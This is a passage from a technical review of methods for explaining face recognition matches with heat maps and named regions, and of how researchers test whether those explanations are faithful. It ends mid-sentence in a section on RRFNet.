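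Lu and colleagues found that a network can match two unrelated faces when both are masked, so CorrRISE masks one image at a time. Methods that put the same patch on both images may have this problem.

Rejected pairs are harder to explain with masks. Their scores are already low, so hiding a region barely changes them. In 2024 Lu and colleagues added a second comparison for these pairs. They build a composite from the second face, with pixels from the first face only where the mask has its patches, and compare it with the second face. The score starts high, and it falls most when the patches bring in the regions where the two people differ most. They multiply this score by λ and add it to the ordinary masked score before computing correlations:

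λ = (s − 1) / (s + 1), where s is the original similarity score

For a pair with a score of 0.1, λ is −0.82 and the composite matters a great deal, but at a score of 0.9, λ is −0.05 and the composite hardly matters. This improved the dissimilarity maps but made the similarity maps slightly worse.

CorrRISE also works for identification, by treating the probe and each candidate as a separate pair. In one search shown by Lu and colleagues, the map for the correct top candidate highlights much of the face, while the maps for the fourth and fifth candidates highlight their glasses. If these maps are faithful, they could give an operator a reason to discount those two candidates.

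### Regions with names

LIME, another black-box method, divides an image into patches of similar pixels, hides different combinations of them, and fits a simple model that predicts the score from which patches are visible. In the four-region example, a model that adds one number for each visible region would fit all six scores exactly and recover 0.45, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. In a real network, the effect of showing the nose may depend on whether the eyes are visible. LIME's model is then only an approximation and may not reflect how the network computed the score.

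SHAP handles such interactions with Shapley values from game theory. It considers every order in which the regions could be revealed, measures how much the score changes when each region appears, and averages the changes for each region. Thirteen regions can be visible or hidden in 8,192 combinations, so KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that builds on LIME, estimates the values from a sample of them.

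In *Bridging Human Concepts and Computer Vision for Explainable Face Verification*, Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues (2024) use 13 regions that people can name. Google's MediaPipe software outlines areas such as the eyes and nose, and the background is one of the 13. They first use KernelSHAP to find the regions that most affect the embedding. KernelSHAP gives each region one value per embedding dimension, and they add up the absolute values. They rank the regions by this sum for each of 200 photographs, combine the rankings with a voting rule, and keep the top eight.

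One way to explain a match is to hide the same named region in both images and record how much the score drops. A greedy version hides the region with the largest effect, leaves it hidden, and then searches for the next one. This can reveal regions that matter in combination. If the network can recognise someone from either eye, hiding one eye may change little, but hiding the other as well could lower the score sharply.

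Larger regions tend to have larger effects, so Doh and colleagues multiply each drop in the score by a weight. For each image, they divide the area of the image by the area of the region, and the weight is the product of the two results. This overcorrects for size. Suppose an eye covers 2% of each image and a cheek 10%. The eye's weight is then 25 times the cheek's, so an eye that lowers the score by 0.01 outranks a cheek that lowers it by 0.2. A reader might conclude that the eye contributed more to the match, when it contributed a twentieth as much.

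Named regions are easier to put in a report than a coloured blob, but the explanation can only use regions on the list. If a match depends on heavy black glasses, hiding the eyes would also hide much of the frames. The chart would then show the eyes as the basis for the match, which would probably give an officer misplaced confidence in it.

### Fine and coarse detail

All the maps so far show where the network gets its information, but not what kind of information it is. A bright cheek could mean that the network uses the shape of the cheek, its skin texture, or noise from the camera.

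Huber and Damer (2024), in *Beyond Spatial Explanations*, separate coarse detail from fine detail. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from slow changes in brightness across the whole face to patterns that alternate every pixel. A standard calculation, the Fourier transform, finds the strength of each pattern. Huber and Damer set one band of frequencies to zero in both images, convert them back into ordinary images and compute the score again. The influence of a band is:

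influence = |original score − score without the band|

They then scale the influences to add up to 1 and draw them as a bar chart. A second chart keeps each influence's sign, to show whether removing that band raised or lowered the score.

In the pairs shown, frequencies from 1 to 28 had the most influence and those from 40 to 56 had little. A frequency of 28 means 28 light-dark cycles across the 112-pixel crop, or one every 4 pixels. The network therefore seems to depend mainly on coarse and medium detail, at least for these pairs. Removing a band usually lowered the score of a matching pair and slightly raised the score of a non-matching one.

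When Huber and Damer shrank the images to a quarter of their width and enlarged them again, the influence moved to lower frequencies. This result is mainly a check of the method, since an image 28 pixels wide cannot contain patterns above frequency 14.

Huber and Damer's result on morphs is more informative. A morph blends the faces of two people, so that both may be able to use a passport with that photograph. They tested about 1,000 morphs from each of three methods against 204 genuine images. For all three methods, the influence was spread over more frequencies and varied more from pair to pair than for genuine images. A heat map could look normal for a morph, with bright eyes and nose, and not show this difference. The frequency chart can't show which parts of the face mattered, because removing a frequency band changes the whole image.

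### Tracing the match back through the network

Excitation backpropagation (EBP) is a white-box method that starts at the output and passes shares of importance back, layer by layer, to the pixels. Each node divides its share among the nodes that feed it, in proportion to their activation times the connecting weight. Inputs with negative weights get nothing, so EBP can show which inputs excited a node but not which ones inhibited it. Suppose a node with a 10% share receives activations of 2, 1 and 3 through weights of 0.5, 1 and −2. The products are 1, 1 and −6, so the first two inputs get 5% each and the third gets nothing.

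EBP was designed for classes. Williford and colleagues start it from a triplet loss instead, a formula that compares the embeddings of a probe (p), a mate (m) and a nonmate (n):

L = max(0, ‖p − m‖² − ‖p − n‖² + α)

Here ‖p − m‖² is the squared distance between the probe and the mate, and α is a margin. The loss is low when the probe is much closer to the mate than to the nonmate. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, so the loss in effect compares two similarity scores.

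Contrastive EBP, an existing variant, discards the activations that two classes share and keeps those that distinguish them. Its maps were noisy on faces, so truncated contrastive EBP keeps only the parts that also rank high on the ordinary EBP map.

Williford and colleagues' own method, subtree EBP, doesn't start from the output. It computes the gradient of the triplet loss for every node in the network and selects the k nodes that do most to favour the mate over the nonmate. It then runs EBP from each of these nodes and averages the resulting maps S₁ to Sₖ, using the sizes of the gradients, w₁ to wₖ, as weights:

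S = (w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + … + wₖSₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Nodes near the image give maps of small spots, nodes in the middle of the network correspond to parts of the face, and nodes near the embedding cover the whole nose and eyes. Combining these maps lets the method detect a difference in one small part of the face that a map from the output might miss. In one example, the nonmate differed from the mate only in the nose, and the combined map marked the nose.

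DISE, the other new method, makes a heat map by adding together weighted random masks. Each mask hides two small areas of the probe, and its weight is the amount by which it shrinks the gap between the probe's squared distances to the nonmate and to the mate. For instance, if the probe has a cosine of 0.7 with the mate and 0.5 with the nonmate, the squared distances are 0.6 and 1.0, a gap of 0.4. If hiding the nose changes the cosines to 0.5 and 0.45, the squared distances become 1.0 and 1.1. The gap falls to 0.1, so the mask gets a weight of 0.3. A mask that widens the gap gets a weight of zero.

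DISE saves time by drawing its masks mostly from regions that EBP has marked as important and leaving out the lower half of the EBP map, so it doesn't waste masks on the background. But if the system matched two photographs because they share a background, DISE would never hide that background, and the map couldn't show the mistake. A developer looking for faults would do better with masks drawn from the whole image.

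### Using gradients of the score

A gradient shows how much an output would change if each pixel changed slightly. One backward pass through the network computes it for all the pixels, so this can be much faster than testing masks one by one. *Efficient Explainable Face Verification based on Similarity Score Argument Backpropagation* (Huber, Luu and colleagues, 2023) uses gradients to make both similarity and dissimilarity maps.

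The method first scales both embeddings to length 1. It then multiplies their corresponding entries and adds up the products to get the similarity score. Each product is called an argument. An argument counts as positive if it is at least as large as the decision threshold divided by the number of dimensions, which is the value each argument would have if all were equal and the score just reached the threshold.

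The embeddings from the first section, A = (2, 1, 2), B = (1, 2, 2) and C = (2, −2, 1), show how this works. With a decision threshold of 0.6 and three dimensions, an argument must reach 0.2. The arguments for A and B are 0.22, 0.22 and 0.44, all positive. For A and C they are 0.44, −0.22 and 0.22, so the second is negative. To make the map of A, the method holds the other embedding fixed and computes:

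map of A = |gradient of the sum of positive arguments| − |gradient of the sum of negative arguments|

It averages the absolute gradients over the three colour channels and blurs the result.

Raising the threshold to 0.7 would require an argument of 0.23. Two of the three arguments for A and B would become negative, even though their cosine of 0.89 is still well above the threshold. The map can therefore change a great deal while the embeddings and the decision stay the same.

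A deeper problem is that this sorting depends on the choice of axes, because rotating the embeddings changes their entries but not the cosines between them. If the space is rotated so that A lies along the first axis, the arguments for A and B become 0.89, 0 and 0, and two of them now count as negative. A network with rotated embeddings would make the same decision on every pair of faces, but this method would draw different maps for it. The part of the map that depends on the axes therefore can't explain why the faces matched, and it isn't clear how large that part is for real networks.

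Gradients are also noisy. A gradient can fluctuate sharply between nearly identical images, and an important dimension may happen to have a gradient close to zero. Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024), in *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation*, address this with a method they call FGGB. It computes a separate gradient map for each of the N dimensions and scales every map to the same overall size, so that none can vanish. It then adds them up:

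map of A = sum over dimensions of scaled gradient map × (argument − threshold / N)

Positive pixels form the similarity map and negative pixels the dissimilarity map. For A and B at a threshold of 0.6, the weights in brackets are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.24. An argument with a weight just above zero therefore has almost no effect, whereas Huber and colleagues' method would count it as fully positive. This makes FGGB less sensitive to small changes in the threshold, but its maps still depend on the choice of axes.

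The weights always add up to the similarity score minus the threshold. For a pair far above the threshold, most of the weight is positive, and there may be little left for the dissimilarity map. Zhang and Günther found that FGGB's dissimilarity maps were largely missing for the matching pairs they show, and attributed this to the method's sensitivity to the threshold. They had to write their own implementation, so the original might behave somewhat differently.

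Zhang and Günther's FAME, from May 2026, needs no threshold and doesn't split the embedding into dimensions. It adapts an adversarial attack, a technique for changing an image slightly to fool a network. To find similar regions, it changes one image in small steps that lower its similarity score, s, with the other image. To find dissimilar regions, it makes changes that raise the score. Each step changes the image x as follows:

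new x = x − (1/255) × gradient / largest absolute value in the gradient

The similarity map uses the gradient of the similarity score s, and the dissimilarity map uses the gradient of 1 − s. Each step changes a pixel by at most one level on the usual 256-level brightness scale. After 500 steps, the heat map is the absolute difference between the changed image and the original, converted to grey and blurred. Rotating the embedding space doesn't affect the result, because the score depends only on the angle between embeddings.

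FAME finds the pixels that would most easily change the score, which may differ from the pixels that produced it. For example, an attacker could lower a match score by adding a faint pattern to a smooth forehead that contributed little to the match, and FAME would then mark the forehead. As the blur increases, the map changes from scattered dots around the nose and mouth to a highlight over almost the whole face. Zhang and Günther also doubt that dissimilar regions always make sense, since it is hard to say which parts of two strangers' faces should differ most, and they concentrate on the similarity maps.

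### Access, cost and typical failures

The table compares what each method needs and how it tends to fail. Unless otherwise noted, the compute listed is for producing maps of both images in a pair with 512-number embeddings.

| Method | Access needed | Approximate cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patches | Embeddings or scores | 2,116 covered images | Map depends on the patch and favours the centre |
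| CorrRISE | Scores | 2,000 masked images | Marks background as dissimilar; weak on rejected pairs |
| Named regions, hidden one at a time | Scores | 26 masked images | Attributes a match on glasses to the eyes |
| Frequency bands 8 wide | Scores | About 14 filtered images | Gives no location |
| Subtree EBP | Weights and a nonmate | One backward pass, then one EBP pass per selected node, for the probe only | Changes with the choice of nonmate |
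| DISE | Weights and a nonmate | One EBP map, then many masked probes | Never tests regions that EBP ranks low |
| Score backpropagation | Weights and threshold | 4 backward passes | Noisy; depends on the embedding's axes |
| FGGB | Weights and threshold | 1,024 backward passes | Depends on the axes; dissimilarity map can vanish |
| FAME | Weights | 2,000 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass | Marks pixels that could change the score but didn't produce it |

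Gradient methods differ in speed, although researchers often describe them as the fast option. Score backpropagation is fast, and Huber and colleagues designed it for cases where a user is waiting for a result. FGGB needs about as many passes as CorrRISE has masks for one image, although software can run many of these passes in parallel. Each of FGGB's gradient maps depends on only one face, so an operator could compute the maps once for a probe and reuse them for every candidate, changing only the weights. CorrRISE would have to score a new set of masked images for each candidate.

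For someone outside the company that made the system, access probably matters more than speed. A police force with a commercial product may receive only scores, which rules out every white-box method in the table. Even black-box methods may be harder to use than they were in the experiments, where researchers usually give the network a face that software has already cropped and aligned. A commercial system crops and aligns the image itself, and it may fail to find a face behind ten black patches or may align it differently from the original. The score would then change for reasons unrelated to the hidden features.

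The methods also disagree. Lu and colleagues compared maps from several of them for one probe and its top-ranked candidate. CorrRISE marked the nose and beard, as did Knoche and Rigoll's sliding patches, while score backpropagation marked the eyebrows and FGGB marked the nose. The network computed only one score for the pair, and looking at the maps doesn't reveal which one best explains that score.

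## How can a face recognition heat map be shown to be right?

To check a heat map directly, we would need to know which pixels produced the score, but nobody can tell that by inspecting a network's millions of weights. A person can mark where two faces look alike to her, but comparing a map with her marks measures plausibility, not faithfulness. The correct map also differs between networks and depends on whether it should explain why two faces matched or why the system preferred one candidate to another.

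Researchers test a heat map by changing the image or the network and measuring the effect. They can repaint part of a face so that only one region can explain the network's decision, hide the pixels that the map ranks highest, or randomize the network's weights and see whether the map changes.

### Repainting one part of the face

Williford and colleagues came closest to an answer key with a test they call the inpainting game. They took 561 photographs of 95 people from IJB-C, a public collection, and had an image generation model repaint, one at a time, eight regions of each photograph: the cheeks and jaw, mouth, nose, left eye, right eye, eyebrows, left half of the face, and right half of the face. This gave 4,488 repainted photographs, each identical to its original outside the repainted region.

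From these they formed 3,648 triplets of a probe, a mate and a nonmate. The nonmate is the mate's photograph with one region repainted, so if the network classifies it as a different person, only that region can be the reason.

The explanation method sees the triplet and maps the regions of the probe that match the mate better than the nonmate. The method never sees a fourth image, a copy of the probe with the same region repainted. The scoring uses this copy as follows:

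1. Select every pixel of the probe whose value on the map is above some threshold.
2. Replace those pixels with the ones from the repainted copy, which gives a "blended probe".
3. Check whether the network now finds the blended probe more similar to the nonmate than to the mate.
4. Lower the threshold and repeat.

A good map flips the identity while marking few pixels outside the repainted region. The false alarm rate is the share of outside pixels marked. Marking the whole face doesn't help, because the probe and its repainted copy are the same outside the region, so the extra pixels only add false alarms. In a photograph of 10,000 pixels with a nose of 600, a 1% false alarm rate allows 94 wrongly marked pixels out of the 9,400 outside the nose. Williford and colleagues count flipped identities rather than the share of the nose that the map covers, because some pixels of a nose matter more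 to identity than others.

The table shows the share of triplets that each method flipped at a 1% false alarm rate on ResNet-101, a 101-layer network. Mean EBP is the ordinary form of excitation backpropagation.

| Method | All regions | Nose | Eyes | Eyebrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISE | 0.438 | 0.691 | 0.627 | 0.723 |
| Subtree EBP | 0.274 | 0.740 | 0.503 | 0.065 |
| Mean EBP | 0.143 | 0.208 | 0.565 | 0.010 |

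Subtree EBP does very badly on eyebrows. Williford and colleagues explain that it can't locate a region more precisely than the network represents it, and this network doesn't represent eyebrows separately from eyes. The map therefore marks the eyes too, which uses up the allowance for false alarms. At a 5% false alarm rate, subtree EBP flips 0.942 of the eyebrow triplets. DISE hides small patches of the image, so it can separate the eyebrows from the eyes even if the network doesn't.

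Mean EBP beats subtree EBP on eyes, even though on this network it marks the eyes and nose whichever nonmate it is given. Its map is close to the warm blob from the first section, so it does well whenever the correct region lies under the blob. It does worse on the eyebrow triplets, so a test of this kind needs to include regions that an unchanging map would miss.

The order of the two new methods reverses on LightCNN, a shallower network, where subtree EBP scores 0.250 and DISE 0.202. DISE still leads on the nose, eyes and eyebrows, so it must do worse on the other regions, such as the mouth, the cheeks and the halves of the face. This may be because DISE draws its masks from areas that EBP ranks highly, which are mostly around the eyes and nose.

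DISE's lead on the deeper networks probably overstates its quality somewhat. Williford and colleagues filled its masks with a blurred image instead of grey because this scored better on the inpainting game, so they tuned the method on the same test used to evaluate it. DISE also works much like the scoring, by altering patches of the probe and checking whether the comparison shifts towards the nonmate.

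The biggest limit is the filtering of triplets. The networks still matched most repainted faces to the same person, and if a network can't tell the faces in a triplet apart, there is no difference to explain. Williford and colleagues therefore kept a triplet only if the network matched the original probe to the mate and the repainted probe to the nonmate, at a threshold with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. Each probe also had to be more similar to its match than to the other identity. For ResNet-101, this left 543 triplets of 84 people, about 15% of the total.

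These are the cases where one region is enough to change the identity. The discarded triplets include those where the network hardly uses the region, or where the evidence is spread so widely that no single region is enough. Real lookalikes probably resemble the second kind, since they tend to differ slightly in many places. The filter also removes every triplet in which the network fails to recognise the mate. The game therefore tests maps only on correct matches, although a detective or a defendant most needs a reliable map when the match is false.

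The game also scores a map only on how well it marks what separates the mate from the nonmate. A map that faithfully showed why the probe matched the mate might mark the eyes and nose every time and score poorly.

### Deleting and inserting pixels

Lu and colleagues object that the inpainting game requires editing thousands of images. Their alternative needs only ordinary test pairs. It adapts two tests from image classification, which track how the probability of a class changes as pixels are removed from an image or added to it. Their version instead tracks verification accuracy over a whole dataset.

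In the deletion test, researchers rank the pixels of every image by their value on the map, mask the top few per cent, and measure the network's accuracy again. They repeat this with larger shares and take the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of pixels masked. If masking 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the pixels gives accuracies of 100, 40, 10, 0 and 0%, averaging each neighbouring pair gives 70, 25, 5 and 0, and the mean of these is a deletion score of 25. A worse map with accuracies of 100, 80, 40, 10 and 0% would score 45. Lower is better, because accuracy falls quickly when the pixels the network needs most are masked first. The insertion test starts from a plain image and adds the pixels back, highest-ranked first, so a higher score is better.

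Lu and colleagues score similarity maps on same-person pairs and dissimilarity maps on different-person pairs. These are their 2024 results on the LFW dataset, in per cent. The last row adds the composite image they introduced for rejected pairs.

| Method | Similarity: deletion | Similarity: insertion | Dissimilarity: deletion | Dissimilarity: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 50.00 | 68.90 | – | – |
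| RISE | 34.46 | 82.82 | – | – |
| Score backpropagation | 27.02 | 83.69 | 48.06 | 93.41 |
| FGGB | 25.67 | 84.43 | 44.99 | 93.06 |
| Sliding patches | 25.54 | 87.13 | 75.59 | 92.70 |
| CorrRISE | 23.37 | 87.15 | 79.64 | 90.23 |
| CorrRISE with composite | 23.46 | 87.17 | 63.65 | 93.60 |

CorrRISE has the best similarity maps, though it leads sliding patches by only 0.02 points on insertion. Its dissimilarity maps were the worst among the four methods that make them. With the composite, these maps rank first on insertion but still rank below both gradient methods on deletion.

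The two tests can disagree even more than this. Zhang and Günther ran both on frontal photographs with a 101-layer network. CorrRISE came last of five methods on deletion, with 86.46, and first on insertion, with 96.81. Both results can be right because the tests measure different things. If a network can recognise a man from either eye, a map that marks only the left eye does well on insertion, since one eye is enough, but badly on deletion, since the other eye remains. A single "faithfulness" score can have only one of these two meanings, so readers need to know which one a paper uses.

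The scores also depend on details of the procedure. In 2023, Lu and colleagues reported a deletion score of 35.21 for sliding patches on LFW, slightly worse than RISE's. In 2024 they reported 25.54, far better than RISE's score, which had barely changed. They don't explain the drop, which is larger than the gap between most of the rival methods. It may come from blurring each map before ranking its pixels, a step in the 2024 procedure that the 2023 description doesn't mention.

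None of these comparisons includes a baseline heat map with the same blob over the centre of the face for every pair, which might also score quite well. Without that baseline, nobody can tell how much of CorrRISE's lead over Grad-CAM comes from explaining each pair and how much from marking the middle of the face more reliably.

For identification, Lu and colleagues run the deletion test by averaging the probe's maps over the top candidates and masking the probe with the result, because testing each map would take too long. CorrRISE leads FGGB by 14.30 to 14.67 when the right person has to rank first. But the test doesn't score the separate maps an operator would look at, and averaging removes the differences between candidates that the operator wants to see.

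In several comparisons, the researchers' own methods scored best. DISE and subtree EBP did so in Williford and colleagues' paper, CorrRISE in both papers by Lu and colleagues, and FAME in most of Zhang and Günther's comparisons. This needn't mean that anyone cheated, since researchers naturally publish methods that do well on their own tests. But it makes results more valuable when they come from researchers who aren't testing a method of their own.

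### Are masked faces a fair test?

When accuracy falls after masking, the network may have lost information it needed, but it may also be reacting to an image unlike those it was trained on. Few training photographs have blacked-out areas, so training did little to determine how the network responds to them. The sharp edges of the masks make the image even more unusual.

The colour of the mask can also matter. Borsukiewicz, Klein and Samhi (2025), in *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks*, blacked out pixels in photographs of people from four ethnic groups. Similarity scores fell most for East Asian and Caucasian faces, whether the researchers chose the pixels with a heat map or at random. They suggest that this could be because black pixels have a bigger effect on lighter skin and because the networks are biased. If they are right about the black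 pixels, a deletion score partly measures the contrast between the mask and the skin.

The objection is especially serious for dissimilarity maps. Accuracy on pairs of different people can fall only if the system starts to accept some of those pairs as matches. Masking both faces can cause such a match even if the map has found no real differences. Zhang and Günther avoid this by masking only the probe.

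Retraining the network on masked images would make the masks familiar, but the test would then be about a different network. ROAD (Remove and Debias), a 2022 method, avoids retraining by filling each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so that the gap blends into its surroundings. This also helps hide the outline of the gap, which can reveal what was removed. For example, a black hole in the shape of a pair of glasses still reveals to the network that the man wears glasses.

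ROAD makes the image less strange, but a face with smooth skin where the nose should be is still unusual. Its results also depend on how much of the image it removes. On ImageNet, which contains photographs of everyday objects and animals, Zhang and Günther found that FAME had the best of five scores when they removed 10% of the pixels and the fourth best when they removed 50%. It isn't clear whether they also used ROAD for faces, because they write in one place that they used its insertion test for face recognition and in another that they followed Lu and colleagues' procedure.

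In the face tests, FAME had the best insertion score in most comparisons and often the best deletion score too. On profile photographs with the largest network, it scored 55.82 on deletion and 96.24 on insertion, against 56.31 and 96.07 for CorrRISE. On the most distant surveillance images, which are closer to what police work with, CorrRISE had the better deletion score on all three networks and FAME had the better insertion score. On the "neutral" photographs of another dataset, every method scored between 50 and 55 on both tests, so those scores are of almost no use for judging the maps.

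Blurring a region instead of blacking it out keeps its colours and avoids hard edges. However, Zhang and Günther point out that modern networks work well on blurred images, so a blurred region may still contain the information the test was meant to remove. The inpainting game handles this problem best because it replaces a nose with another realistic nose. Its blended probes can still be odd, with part of the new nose joined to part of the old one.

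### Randomising the network

The third kind of test alters the network instead of the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output, and compared the maps before and after. A map that hardly changes can't be showing what the network learned. The test is aimed at methods that produce maps like the blob in the first section.

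Lu and colleagues randomised all the weights of a face recognition network and ran CorrRISE on it. The maps for the trained network highlighted parts of the face, while the maps for the random one looked like nonsense. They judged this by eye from example images and did not measure how much the maps had changed.

This is reasonable evidence that CorrRISE doesn't just highlight the centre of the face, but the test is easy to pass. CorrRISE calculates its maps from the network's scores, so a network with very different scores will almost always produce a different map. The test would be more informative for Knoche and Rigoll's sliding patches, because their formula is biased towards the centre.

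Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that researchers shouldn't use these checks to rank heat map methods. They compared several methods on ImageNet classifiers. Guided backpropagation, which traces an output back to the pixels and passes on only positive signals, did poorly on the randomisation check. But it clearly beat plain gradients when Binder and colleagues blurred the top-ranked regions and measured how far the prediction score fell.

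One reason for the disagreement is that the check rewards noise. Researchers usually compare the two maps with a measure of structural similarity, and a low similarity counts as good. Part of the formula is:

(2 × covariance of the maps + C) / (variance of map 1 + variance of map 2 + C)

C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, two identical maps have a covariance of 1 and score 2.01 / 2.01, or 1. Two maps of random noise have a covariance of about zero and score about 0.01 / 2.01, or 0.005. A method that drew random dots would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Gradients are quite noisy, which helps to explain why they score so well.

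The other reason is that randomising only the later layers leaves the earlier ones working as before. If the early layers don't respond to a plain patch of background, the random layers after them can't either, so a faithful map should keep it dark. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry activations around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a 34-layer network, the explanation stayed largely the same because most of the signal had bypassed that layer.

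Strong activations also tend to keep their influence when weights are randomised. Binder and colleagues consider a single node with random weights and two groups of inputs of equal size, where every activation in one group is at least ten times any in the other. They prove that the chance of the weaker group outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one is at most about 3%. A bright area on the map may therefore stay bright after randomisation, and this is not a fault in the method.

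Binder and colleagues still accept the check as a pass-or-fail test, which is how Lu and colleagues used it. Randomising every layer also leaves no trained layers to keep the map stable. Binder and colleagues concede that their own preferred test, which hides regions of the image, is imperfect too, because it produces implausible images and its results depend on how the regions are hidden. But it tests the map on the network that people will use rather than on a randomised one.

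### What the maps say about face recognition networks

The most consistent finding is that the centre of the face matters most. Borsukiewicz and colleagues made heat maps for nine networks from photographs of 1,000 celebrities, using a method that multiplies activations by the gradient of the similarity score. Depending on the network, 18.9% to 29.7% of the top 1% of pixels were on the nose. Lower-ranked pixels covered almost the whole face, and some were on hair, clothes and background. For one of the ten people whose results they list, glasses accounted for 15% of the top pixels, so the example of two men matched by their glasses is plausible.

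In a test of the maps, blacking out the top 1% of pixels lowered the similarity score by 0.115 on average, compared with 0.029 for the same number of random pixels. The maps came from only one of the nine networks, but on all nine the score fell more than it did with random pixels. This is good evidence that the marked areas matter to face recognition networks generally. It is weaker evidence that the map is faithful to the particular network it came from. The baseline was also easy to beat, because the random pixels could come from anywhere in the image. Taking them from the eyes and nose would have made the test harder.

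Borsukiewicz and colleagues also conclude that networks use different regions for different people. On a scale from 0 to 1, maps of the same person overlapped by 0.20 to 0.57 on average, depending on the layer and network, while maps of different people overlapped by 0.04 to 0.13. But the researchers aligned each person's photographs to a reference photograph of that person, so maps of different people may overlap less partly because features such as the nose were in different places. Aligning all the photographs to one template, as face recognition systems normally do, would show how much of the difference remains.

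Williford and colleagues looked at maps for many triplets of unrepainted photographs and found no evidence that face recognition networks use scars, moles or other marks, although forensic examiners look for them. They also saw almost no activation on the shape of the head, and concluded that none of the networks they tested used the hair or chin. The maps changed with the pose of the probe and the choice of nonmate. The better-performing LightCNN used the brow and mouth more than a weaker network did.

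The finding about moles is easy to overstate. It comes from viewing the maps, not from the inpainting game, whose eight regions included no scars or moles. The maps came from EBP and its variants, and the best of these, subtree EBP, could hardly separate eyebrows from eyes on ResNet-101 at a 1% false alarm rate. A mole is much smaller, about 3 pixels across if it is 4 millimetres wide and a face 140 millimetres wide fills 100 pixels. A network could therefore use moles without any of these maps showing it.

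The finding may still be true, and testing it directly would be fairly simple. Someone could paint over moles with matching skin, do the same to plain patches of cheek nearby, and compare how far the similarity scores fall. If removing the mole lowers the score more than repainting the cheek does, the network uses moles.

Heat maps for false matches need to be tested too. Lu and colleagues show two pairs of strangers that a network wrongly accepted, with maps that highlight the nose and mouth. They scored similarity maps only on same-person pairs, and the inpainting game leaves out the network's mistakes, so neither test covers maps like these. To check whether the mouth caused a false match, a developer could repaint it on one of the faces and see whether the score drops below the threshold, then repaint other regions of the same size to see whether they have the same effect.

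## Can a model be built so that its score explains itself?

Heat maps need so much testing because a separate method produces them after the network has computed its score, and the map may not match the computation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that when a decision can send someone to prison or harm their health, people should avoid this problem by using a model whose own calculation they can follow.

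Rudin's main argument is that an explanation of an opaque model can't be faithful to it everywhere, because an explanation that was would be a readable copy, and nobody would need the original. If the explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user doesn't know which. Even where the two agree, the explanation may misdescribe how the model works, since two models can reach the same answer in different ways. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, because age and criminal history are correlated with race.

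This argument works best against methods like LIME, which fit a second model to imitate the first. A narrower claim can be entirely true without copying the network. For example, anyone who can run the system can check the claim that painting over the glasses takes this score below the threshold.

Rudin rejects the usual objection that readable models must be less accurate, which in face recognition would mean more false matches or more missed ones. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but three if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences predict new arrests about as well on data from one Florida county. She suspects that simple models can often match complex ones, because limited data usually allow many different models of similar accuracy, and a large enough set of them probably includes a readable one.

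But a pixel doesn't mean anything to a judge the way a previous offence does. Rudin accepts that deep networks have a large advantage on images and that "readable" is harder to define there. She still expects researchers to find ways to build in some forms of readability without losing accuracy.

### Comparing faces cell by cell

An ordinary face recognition network ends with a layer that mixes the whole grid of features into one embedding. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *xCos*, removed that layer and kept a grid of 7 by 7 cells with 32 numbers in each. Their system computes a cosine between each cell and the cell in the same place in the other photograph. A small attention network then takes both grids and gives each cell a weight. The 49 weights are positive and add up to 1:

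xCos = sum over the cells of (weight of the cell × cosine of the two matching cells)

A user can view two maps, one of the local similarities and one of the weights. In one example, the system wrongly rejected two images of the same person, and the maps suggest that a visible hand caused the error.

Lin and colleagues compared xCos with an ordinary ArcFace network that they retrained with the same settings. xCos was 0.1 points less accurate on LFW and 0.2 to 2.2 points more accurate on six other benchmarks. However, the ArcFace network was a weak baseline. It scored 91.60% on AgeDB, which tests matching across ages, while Xu, Lu and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Discriminative Deep Feature Visualization for Explainable Face Recognition*, report 98.03% for ArcFace.

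Xu and colleagues also replaced the last layer, using one that preserves the link between features and locations on the face. A second network uses that link to draw heat maps. Their system slightly beat ArcFace on three benchmarks but scored about half a point lower on IJB-B and IJB-C, which contain many lower-quality images. On IJB-C it scored 95.95%, compared with 96.45% for ArcFace, or about a seventh more failures.

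The sum in xCos is easy to check, but the weights are harder to interpret. Suppose a face has only two cells, with cosines of 0.8 and 0.2. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 0.74, and weights of 0.3 and 0.7 give 0.38. At a threshold of 0.6, the system would accept the pair with the first weights and reject it with the second, although the local similarities are the same. The attention network is trained to get the total right, not to produce weights that a person would find reasonable, so the weight map shows how much each cell contributed to the score but not why it got its weight.

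The learned weights made little difference to accuracy. When Lin and colleagues gave every cell a weight of 1/49, average accuracy over the seven benchmarks was 94.2%, compared with 94.4% with attention. A bright cell on the weight map may therefore not have mattered much to the decision.

The local similarities can also mislead, because in a deep network a cell near the forehead can depend on pixels around the nose, as Zhang and Günther's test showed. A high cosine in the forehead cell therefore doesn't prove that the foreheads matched.

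Lin and colleagues also trained xCos to reproduce the scores of an existing ArcFace network. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.98 over 6,000 LFW pairs, and Lin and colleagues suggest that the maps offer one interpretation of how the original network reaches its result. Rudin's point about COMPAS applies here, because two systems can agree on scores while using different parts of the face, so the maps are only evidence about xCos.

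### Adding up patches

The receptive field of a feature is the part of the image that can affect it. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, by Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues, introduces RRFNet, a system that keeps this part small. RRFNet cuts a 112 by 112 pixel face crop into overlapping patches and runs the same network on each patch separately, so the features of a forehead patch can't contain information about the nose. One version uses 33 patches that are 28 pixels wide, and the other uses five that are 56 pixels wide. The network computes a vector of 512 numbers for each patch, and the average of these vectors is the embedding of the face.

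Because the embedding is an average, the cosine between two faces splits into comparisons between patches. If aᵢ is the embedding of patch i in the first photograph and bⱼ is the embedding of patch j in the second, then:

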